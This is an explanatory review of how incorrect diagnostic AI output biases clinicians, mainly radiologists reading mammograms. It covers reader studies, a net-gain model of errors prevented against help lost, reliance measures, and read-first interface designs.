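# Reading-workflow and interface designs that limit anchoring on incorrect AI output in clinical diagnosis

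## How a wrong AI output changes a clinician's reading

Diagnostic AI is software that analyses a medical image or a patient's record and returns an assessment, such as a score, a mark on a suspicious spot, a category or a named diagnosis. Image-analysis aids date from the 1990s, when they were called computer-aided detection or diagnosis (CAD). In most uses, a clinician still makes the decision and is expected to catch the software's mistakes. But the output changes how the clinician examines and judges the case, so when the software is wrong, clinicians often make errors they would not have made alone. Researchers and developers have therefore tried changing when the output appears, what form it takes, and which cases it is shown for.

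Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists read large numbers of images, nearly all of them normal. Screening of 2.15 million women in 2024/25 found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high*, 2026).

### From image to recall decision

A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two views of each breast. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish programme in which two radiologists read every examination. If either flags something, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or send her a letter saying she is healthy. England has a similar step called arbitration, which Public Health England's *Arbitration guidance* defines as the process that follows when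 readers cannot agree whether a woman should go to an assessment clinic or back to routine screening.

AI can enter at almost any point along this route. Before anyone opens the images, it can sort examinations by likely risk, so that one radiologist gets a worklist full of probable cancers. It can replace one of the two readers. It can put scores and marks on the images while a radiologist reads them, which is concurrent reading if the output is visible from the start. The same scores and marks can then turn up again in the consensus discussion. (Regulators clear a given device for only some of these uses.)

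The Lunit software used in the Swedish study scores each suspicious region from 0 to 100, and the highest score in the four images becomes the score for the whole examination. Regions scoring 10 or above get a coloured mark. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a second cut-off, at 40, to turn the examination score into a yes or no. Lowering such a cut-off, called an operating threshold, finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 44-year-old woman whose mammogram a radiologist read as normal on a busy day. Lunit's software later marked an area in it with a score of 38, and a biopsy found an aggressive cancer there. Assuming this version of the software scores like the one in the Swedish study, a threshold of 10 would catch this cancer, but a threshold of 40 would classify the examination as normal.

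Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a program calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it calls normal. A radiologist who called every mammogram abnormal would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so neither number means much without the other.

Researchers usually measure both in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with known answers. Clinicians typically read the cases once with AI and once without, some weeks apart so that they forget the images. Because the answers are known, researchers can analyse the cases the AI got wrong (AI-wrong cases) separately from those it got right (AI-right cases). An overall average can hide the harm from wrong AI output if readers do better on the many AI-right cases and much worse on the few AI-wrong ones.

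### Automation bias and anchoring

People use the terms "automation bias" and "anchoring" loosely, often for the same event. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion in place of one's own judgement. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Anchoring is the tendency for the first judgement or value a person meets to pull their final judgement towards it. The anchor can come from any source, including the clinician's own first impression.

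Chotai and colleagues illustrate over-reliance on earlier reports with a case in which the anchor was a radiologist's reading, not an AI output. In 2015 a radiologist interpreted scattered calcium deposits in a 43-year-old woman's right breast as benign. It was not until 2020 that a different radiologist described them as slowly multiplying and suspicious in shape, and further tests led to a diagnosis of a 4.5 cm non-invasive cancer.

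*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Some experts replaced their own correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI, at a rate of 7%. Anchoring on the first value does not explain these reversals, because it would have led the experts to keep their own estimates.

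Aubreville also estimated how far the AI's number dragged the experts' numbers towards it, with a model of weighted averaging. In its simplest form:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's value is 60%, a weight (w) of 0.3 on the AI's value moves the pathologist 30% of the way toward it, to 32%. The experts gave the AI's advice a positive weight, which grew under time pressure, although time pressure did not make outright reversals more frequent. Aubreville calls this pull "anchoring", but w does not show whether the experts moved because of when they saw the number or because a machine produced it.

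Holding the reading order constant and changing the source of the first read is one way to separate anchoring from deference to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers followed a first read from either an AI or a person. When the first read was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI, whereas deference to machines would predict lower odds. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites another experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered about equally. So some of what is called automation bias is probably a general effect of taking advice. The distinction between anchoring and deference matters for design because having the clinician read first removes the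 AI's output as an anchor but doesn't stop the clinician from deferring to it afterwards.

### False alarms and missed findings

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a false alarm. In an omission error, the clinician misses something because the software missed it. A radiologist can examine the spot a false alarm marks and disagree. When the software misses a finding, it marks nothing to check, so the only protection is to search the whole image as if the software were not running.

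*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both omission and commission errors in a drug-prescribing experiment. Correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no system. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions.

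The best measurement of omission in breast screening comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's AI marks on screen, at a threshold of 10. The set held 26 cancers that the AI had found, 14 that it had missed, 14 healthy cases with false marks and six healthy cases without.

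On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (between five and six) with it.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect, with median specificity on those 14 healthy cases rising from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. These images were hard for people too, since the typical reader working alone had correctly passed only three of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these images, on which the AI made three false marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in it when reading alone, and two did with the AI. Perhaps readers find a low score next to a mark reassuring. A score of 35 counts as a false alarm at a threshold of 10, but at the Swedish study's threshold of 40 the same output would have counted as a correct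 "normal".

Part of this may be explained by the order of the rounds. Every reader did the unaided round first, and they may have called fewer things abnormal in the second, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The eye-tracking is some evidence that the way they searched changed. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, against 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI, against 0.56 without it. (AuntMinnie attaches the second pair of figures to the missed cancers; the study's abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, both attach it to the false alarms.) According to Hall, gaze did not change when the AI was right. But a drop of 0.03 fixations per second does little to explain missing four or five more cancers out of 14, and some readers may have looked straight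 at the lesion and dismissed it.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. This search pattern becomes harmful when the cancer is in an area they now examine less.

In an earlier study from 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. A fake AI system suggested a category for each mammogram through a mock interface with its own heat map, as RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* shows. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

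| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are huge, but every radiologist saw a suggestion on every case, so the table compares right advice with wrong advice and doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have read those 12 mammograms without a suggestion. Taib and colleagues did have that unaided baseline. Choosing the exact category is also a finer task than deciding on recall, and a radiologist can choose the wrong category but still make the right recall decision.

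Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same pattern with commercial software and brain scans. Nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Three first-year residents rated the falsely marked spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For three board-certified general radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14, which was not statistically significant. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI.

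Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. A false mark could therefore have influenced readers because it came from an AI (automation bias) or because they saw it first (anchoring), and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The residents' doubts led them to recommend more follow-up MRIs for the false findings, with recommendations rising from 9 to 21. Two radiologists also told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation with breast-imaging residents. In cases where the residents chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time, which a study that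 scored only the diagnosis would not detect.

Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the software missed. Many of their readers assumed its makers had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about misses. That is worrying in light of the British result. Experience seems to protect radiologists fairly well against false marks but much less well against missing ones.

### Why these figures do not give real-world rates

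All these experiments used test sets enriched with disease, AI errors, or both. The researchers had little choice, because at the English detection rate only about one in 120 ordinary screening mammograms would show cancer. But the resulting sets are very different from an ordinary worklist. In the study by Taib and colleagues, two thirds of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60.

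*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google system on 115,973 NHS mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1% and its specificity 94.3%. The detection figures imply roughly 17 cancers per 1,000 women over that period. Among those 1,000 women, the system would miss about eight cancers and wrongly flag about 56 healthy women. AI misses therefore make up less than 1% of examinations, compared with 23% in the British test set. An unaided radiologist would also have missed many of those eight cancers, since the human first readers had a sensitivity of only 43.7%.

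Enriching a study set with cancer cases also changes how radiologists read. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, and compared the original screening decisions with new readings by study radiologists.

| Reading of the same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test set, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test set, with AI | 75% | 86% |

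Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how much cancer the set contained and unintentionally began to flag more. The original readings were also done by different radiologists, who had earlier images and patient histories that the study radiologists lacked. The AI's threshold of 40 came from an earlier study, which had matched it to the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, and using the AI partly reversed the increase in flagging. With it, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. If the readers in the study by Taib and colleagues were similarly alert, their 71% without AI is higher than it would be in ordinary practice, and the fall to 39% is measured from an inflated baseline.

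The British study could also understate how much wrong output sways readers, because they are more likely to suspect software that is wrong on half the cases than software that has been right for months. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. The study's readers had little previous exposure to AI, and routine users might be more wary than they were or much less so.

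Sánchez concludes that the two mammography experiments with high error rates establish "susceptibility and not realistic effect sizes", which seems right. The direction of the effect is much safer to rely on than its size. Ten experienced readers read the same images with and without the software, and found far fewer of the cancers it had missed when they were using it.

Developers, hospitals and regulators have several ways to try to prevent this:

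- The clinician can complete an independent first read, and ideally record it, before any AI output is visible.
- The interface can hide AI findings until the reader clicks for them.
- The display can add a confidence score, change how it marks a region, or save the clinician's judgement from before and after the AI result.
- The system can withhold results in which its confidence is low, or show only certain findings.
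- A screening programme can route each case to the AI, to one human reader or to several, according to the AI's score.
- The AI can check the clinician's finished decision and appear only when the two disagree.
- A doctor using a language model can commit to a diagnosis before asking for the model's.
- A regulator can specify on a device's label at what point in the reading clinicians may consult it.

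## What it takes for a design to help: errors prevented against help lost

Almost any of these designs can look good if researchers count only the cases where the AI is wrong, because the easiest way to protect clinicians from wrong output is to get them to ignore the output in general. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two hypothetical interventions. Suppose an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven right and three wrong. With the first intervention, users follow only three recommendations, all correct, and override the other seven. They catch every AI mistake but reject four correct recommendations, so they get six of the ten decisions right. With the second, users follow nine recommendations, including all three mistakes, and override a correct one, so they also get six right. On the cases where the AI is wrong, the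 first group scores 100% and the second scores zero, yet both groups are 60% accurate overall, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

### Net gain and the break-even error rate

Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. In those cases, readers make more errors with the AI than without it, and h (for harm) is the increase in their error rate. If radiologists misread 20% of the AI-wrong cases on their own and 50% with the AI, h is 0.30. In the remaining cases, readers make fewer errors with the AI, and b (for benefit) is the reduction. The net gain, in errors avoided per case, is:

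net gain = (1 − e) × b − e × h

The AI breaks even when this equals zero, which happens at:

e = b / (b + h)

If the AI is wrong more often than that, clinicians do better without it.

An invented example shows how the choice between two designs can depend on e. Design A shows the AI's marks from the start and has h = 0.30 and b = 0.067. Design B hides the marks until the reader clicks, as researchers have tested in mammography. In this example, it has h = 0.20 and b = 0.05.

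| AI error rate (e) | Errors avoided per 1,000 cases, design A | Errors avoided per 1,000 cases, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 38 |
| 10% | 30 | 25 |
| 14.5% | 14 | 14 |
| 20% | −6 | 0 |

When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, A does slightly better than B. At 20%, B prevents as many errors as it causes, while A causes more than it prevents. B becomes the better choice above about 14.5%, where A's extra harm when the AI is wrong starts to outweigh its extra benefit when the AI is right. A comparison that included only cases where the AI is wrong would favor B at every error rate.

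This is also a reason to distrust the overall average from an enriched reader study. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the study by Taib and colleagues, so the net result applies to a clinic where e is 47%. If researchers report b and h separately, a hospital can at least calculate the net result using its own AI's error rate.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites empirical work by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an automated aid may be worse than none once its reliability falls below 70–75%. That threshold roughly corresponds to a break-even error rate of 25–30%, which would make h two to three times as large as b.

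That figure wouldn't be right for every reader, though, since b cannot exceed the reader's own error rate on the AI-right cases. Good readers therefore have less to gain from the AI, and less harm is enough to cancel that gain. A radiologist who misreads only 3% of the AI-right cases when reading without the AI has a b of at most 0.03, so with h at 0.30 the break-even rate would be at most 9%.

### Weighting missed disease above false alarms

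The formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer is very different from an unnecessary recall. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, consider misses more serious, but note that false alarms can also cause anxiety, delay future mammograms, and lead to follow-up tests that are expensive and often invasive.

Suppose the two invented designs are used at a 10% error rate in a clinic where disease is common, and that all the errors they prevent are false alarms and all the errors they add are missed disease. Per 1,000 cases, A prevents 60 false alarms and adds 30 misses, while B prevents 45 and adds 20. A is better if misses and false alarms count equally. If one miss counts as much as two false alarms, B is better, because its net gain is 5 and A's is zero. If one miss counts as much as three, both designs are worse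 than no AI.

The weighting can also favour A. If A prevents misses but adds false alarms, counting each miss as two false alarms makes A the better design even at a 20% error rate.

h can differ between the two kinds of error, and can even have opposite signs. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed fell by 32 percentage points, while their median specificity on the AI's false alarms rose by 18. Averaging the two changes gives an h of about 0.07, which would hide a large increase in missed cancers.

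### General distrust and discrimination

A design that makes readers disregard the AI in a random half of cases halves both b and h. The net gain therefore halves, and the break-even error rate stays the same. If the AI was helping, the design loses half of that help, and if it was doing harm, switching the AI off would remove all of the harm instead of half. So uniform distrust is never the best option, at least in this simple model. To improve on both unchanged use of the AI and switching it off, a design has to raise b relative to h, which requires clinicians to follow the AI more readily when it is right than when it is wrong.

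Compared with A, Design B cuts the harm by a third and the benefit by a quarter, which raises the break-even rate only slightly, from 18% to 20%. Most of its protection in cases where the AI is wrong comes from readers using the AI less.

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (Kocak and Cuocolo, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for a systematic tendency to ignore AI output because of mistrust, inconsistency or bad experience. Radiologists may already lose a good deal of help by giving the AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and did not perform better on average when shown them. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. If both rest partly on the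 same shadow in an image, agreement between them should count for less than agreement between independent sources. A general warning against trusting the AI could make radiologists underweight it further, and would not correct their assumption of independence.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the two problems separately. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but picks the best cases for it. "Discrimination loss" is the performance gap between the two. "Reliance loss" is what the ideal decision-maker could still gain by following the AI more or less often.

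Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI too often, but correcting that alone would have gained them very little, because most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The benchmark in the main analysis is too generous, since it in effect assumes knowledge of which adviser is right on each question, but a coarser version led to the same conclusion.

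A warning can reduce errors from incorrect AI output without losing the benefit of correct output. Kunar and Watson taught people with no medical training to find masses pasted into mammograms. Red boxes marked suspected masses, sometimes in the wrong place. In the first experiment, a mild warning that the boxes could cause missed cancers made no difference compared with a message praising them. In the second, stronger messages told one group to ignore the boxes and the other to use them. The warned group made fewer false alarms and fewer misses when the boxes were wrong, and still benefited when the boxes were right.

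In Kunar and Watson's explanation, people still benefit from boxes they ignore because a red box catches the eye whether or not they trust it, so a correct one still leads them to the mass. If so, the warning would mainly affect whether people keep searching after they dismiss a box.

Two things make this less encouraging for screening. The comparison group was told to use the boxes, so some of the difference may come from that group relying on them more than it otherwise would have. When 10% of images contained a mass instead of 50%, the warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses, and the prevalence in real screening is far lower than 10%.

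### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" to mean accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often people's final answers match right advice and differ from wrong advice. But this count can include cases where a radiologist agreed with a correct AI and would have reached the same answer without it.

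Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording a decision before the advice and another after it. They define two measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

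General distrust raises RSR and lowers RAIR. Better discrimination raises at least one of them without lowering the other.

Both measures enter the net-gain formula through b and h. If we ignore cases where people change an answer the AI agreed with, h is the share of AI-wrong cases that the person gets right without AI, multiplied by (1 − RSR). b is the share of AI-right cases that the person gets wrong without AI, multiplied by RAIR. Two groups of clinicians with identical RAIR and RSR can therefore have very different b and h, depending on how often their errors coincide with the AI's.

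Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Change in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | −1.6 points |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | +2.5 points |

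If participants working alone did equally well on both halves, these figures give an h of about 0.16 in both groups, and a b of 0.13 without the highlighting and 0.18 with it. The formula then predicts a loss of about one point without the highlighting and a gain of about one point with it, which matches the observed changes, at least in direction.

Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighting did not simply increase reliance on the AI, because RSR did not drop significantly. This is weak evidence, since RSR did drop a little and the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice,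 so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The measures require a recorded first decision, which is a practical drawback when comparing clinical designs. Concurrent reading does not produce one, and asking for one changes the reading because people may anchor on their own first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score that needs only the AI's accuracy, the final accuracy and how often people followed the AI. It runs from 0, for the worst accuracy possible at that rate of following, to 1, for the best. The score has to be read alongside accuracy. In their hypothetical example, the group that overrides seven recommendations scores 1 and the group that overrides one scores 0, although both make four errors.

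RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. If a radiologist and the AI both overlook a cancer, and the radiologist doesn't look again because the AI flagged nothing, neither measure changes.

Most experience with these measures comes from outside medicine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers.

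### When the AI's errors become rarer

These designs may still matter as AI gets more accurate, because clinicians may check a more accurate system less carefully. The harm in the formula is e × h, so halving the AI's error rate, e, halves the harm if h stays the same. But less careful checking would raise h, and if h doubled, the harm would not fall at all.

The most direct evidence that people behave this way comes from a hiring experiment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that most of them received. The recruiters knew which kind they had. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and assessed them less accurately than those with the weaker AI. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

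Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which people check a case only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. They check every case when the AI is useless and have no need to check any when it is perfect. Between these extremes, a better AI leaves them in doubt less often, so they miss a larger share of its remaining errors. The model assumes that checking always produces the right answer, which is not true of mammograms.

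Research on other kinds of automation suggests the same. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment with people supervising AI agents, some of whose work contained hidden defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If vigilance fades that fast, readers will almost always be inattentive when an AI that errs once in a hundred cases makes a mistake, but the numbers are too small to be reliable.

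The rarity of cancer is an additional problem in breast screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that people searching images miss a large proportion of rare targets even without AI. Cancers that the AI has missed are rarer than cancers in general, and they become rarer as the software improves.

None of these experiments varied the AI's error rate for clinicians, so it is unknown how steeply h rises in a reading room. However, h cannot exceed the share of AI-wrong cases that clinicians would have got right alone. If that share is 70%, an AI with a 1% error rate can add at most 7 errors per 1,000 cases, even if clinicians accept every wrong output. A moderately good AI can add more. A hospital that measured h with one version of the software should measure it again after an upgrade, since h may have changed.

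## Reading first and seeing the AI result afterwards

The most direct way to keep a wrong AI output from steering a clinician's search is to leave it off the screen until the search is over. Software built for this takes the clinician through four steps:

1. The clinician examines the whole case with no AI output visible.
2. The clinician enters a provisional answer, such as a BI-RADS category or a list of findings.
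3. The software reveals the AI's result, usually when the clinician clicks a button.
4. The clinician confirms the provisional answer or revises it, and signs the final one.

Hospitals can enforce this order loosely or strictly. The loose form is a mental first read, which asks clinicians to make up their minds before they look at the AI's result. A Danish screening programme, for example, instructs radiologists to look at the AI's marks after their own read. A hurried reader can still look at the marks first, and nobody can tell afterwards who did.

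In a documented first read, the reader writes down a provisional answer, which makes the step harder to skip. But the record may not reflect an unaided reading if the AI's marks are already on screen or if the reader can later overwrite the first answer. A locked first read prevents both problems, because the software hides the AI's output until the reader has entered an answer and then preserves that answer next to the final one. The reader can still change the final decision after seeing the AI's output, since otherwise they would get no benefit from it.

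### Why committing first might help, and how it can fail

Reading first may make the search more complete. If the readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had searched unaided first, they would have recorded most of the cancers the AI missed, before its blank result could affect where they looked. To lose one of those cancers afterwards, a reader would have to withdraw a recorded finding, which is a more deliberate step than failing to look.

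The other possible benefit of reading first is that clinicians tend to anchor on an answer they have committed to, which works against the pull of the AI's answer. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form a separate estimate to weigh against it.

A fuller search helps when the AI has missed something and only takes extra time when it hasn't. The rival anchor makes clinicians resist good and bad advice equally, so they keep more of their correct first answers (a higher RSR) but also more of their wrong ones (a lower RAIR). If reading first works mainly by making clinicians stick to their first answers, it has the same effect as general distrust of the AI and adds a step.

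Reading first can also fail in the opposite way, if clinicians commit to a correct answer and then give it up after seeing the AI result, as some of Aubreville's pathologists did. A reader who knows the AI will check the image afterwards might also search less carefully the first time, which would remove the main benefit of reading first.

### Provisional answers in veterinary radiology

The most detailed test of reading first is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, they decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence percentage for each finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight entered provisional answers, clicked a button to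 reveal the output, and could then revise their answers.

Earlier experiments had mostly used lay people doing non-clinical tasks, with mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice relied less on it when it was wrong. Green and Chen found that people who committed first made slightly better predictions, and a previous experiment by Fogliato's own group found no difference. People doing an unfamiliar task online have no settled way of working, so it was not obvious which result would hold for radiologists, who have years of habit.

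The veterinary radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they answered first. This gap is small partly because only 7% of the findings were present, so radiologists could agree with the AI most of the time by answering "no". The gap was wider on the findings the AI flagged. Radiologists reported 71% of these when they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% when they answered first.

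The red triangles give clearer evidence that the AI's output caused this. A finding at 59% confidence is practically the same as one at 60%, but only the second gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the 60% cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a curve to the whole range of confidence values and estimated that the jump at the cut-off was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the output from the start and 11 for those who answered first. Answering first therefore roughly halved the triangle's influence.

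Fogliato and colleagues judged whether the AI was right by comparing its findings with the majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists. Because they had deliberately chosen images on which those radiologists disagreed, the vote did not always give a dependable answer. They therefore separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong only for the types of finding that radiologists disagree about least.

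| What the AI did | Readers' error | Error rate, AI visible from the start | Error rate, provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a finding that was absent | Reported it | 41% | 36% |
| Missed a finding that was present | Missed it too | 27% | 25% |
| Correctly flagged a finding | Missed it | 11% | 8% |
| Correctly left a finding unflagged | Reported it | 4% | 6% |

The radiologists who answered first were less likely to follow the AI's false alarms, but raised more false alarms of their own where the AI had correctly flagged nothing. They also missed fewer of the findings the AI correctly flagged (third row), although they should have missed more if answering first makes people ignore the AI. That result may well be noise, since the two groups had only eight and eleven radiologists.

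For false alarms and misses combined, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. At those rates, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and in the experiment it was wrong on 6%. This threshold is very uncertain, because the standard error on the four-point gain is more than four points. But it is consistent with overall accuracy, which was 91% with the AI visible from the start and 90% with a provisional answer first.

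### How rarely the radiologists revised

The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI result made 10,560 decisions and changed 70 of them afterwards. In 47 of these changes they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it hadn't. Judging from the published percentages, they had initially left out roughly 450 flagged findings and reported roughly 770 unflagged ones. So they added about 10% of the flagged findings they had left out, and withdrew only about 2% of the unflagged findings they had reported.

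The 2% figure is encouraging for anyone worried about omission errors, because a blank AI result almost never made a radiologist drop a finding already recorded. Most of those findings were probably wrong, though. The AI missed 18% of the 91 findings that were present, or about 16, so the eight radiologists could have been right at most about 130 times when they reported something it had not flagged. They kept about 750 such findings, so at least 600 were false alarms by the majority vote. A majority vote is a weak standard for images chosen for disagreement, but the radiologists still left a lot of potentially useful disagreement with the AI unexamined.

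Answering first was not the main cause of this, however. Radiologists who saw the AI result from the start reported 7% of unflagged findings, compared with 8% for those who answered first, and the difference was not significant. In the mammography study, by contrast, the cancers readers missed were the unmarked ones. The answer form may explain the difference between the studies. Both groups had the same 33 questions for every image, which may have served as a checklist that kept them searching, although they could skip questions because the default answer was "no". Mammogram readers have no such list, so an independent first read might protect them more than it did the radiologists reading dog X-rays.

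Fogliato and colleagues also examined which findings accounted for radiologists following the AI less when they answered first. For findings that need urgent care, radiologists reported 67% of those the AI flagged when its output was visible from the start and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but it is plausible that people rely on the AI most where they think a mistake matters least. If so, answering first mainly protects the less important findings.

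Seeing the AI result from the start also affected when radiologists wanted a second opinion. For each finding, they said whether they would ask a colleague before making the final call. Both groups said they would for about 1% of findings. When a radiologist reported something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the AI result from the start wanted a colleague's view 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, those who had seen the AI result from the start wanted a colleague's view less often, at 1% compared with 3%. The standard errors are large, and some radiologists never asked for help.

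I would still take the pattern seriously, because when a radiologist and the AI disagree, one of them is wrong, and asking a colleague is a sensible way to find out which. A design that leaves readers more comfortable with disagreement protects them from giving in to bad advice, but also makes them less likely to treat disagreement as a warning of a possible error.

### How much help readers lose

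Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, compared the two orders in breast ultrasound. Three radiologists rated 500 lesions for suspicion of cancer, first alone and again after seeing the AI's assessment. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the lesions with the assessment visible from the start. (The paper calls this second arrangement "independent" reading, which is confusing, since it is concurrent reading.)

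The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Radiologist | Alone | AI shown after own rating | AI visible from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

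On average, the AI added 0.033 when the radiologists had already rated the lesion and 0.067 when they hadn't, so reading first roughly halved the benefit. Only the gains with the AI visible from the start were statistically significant.

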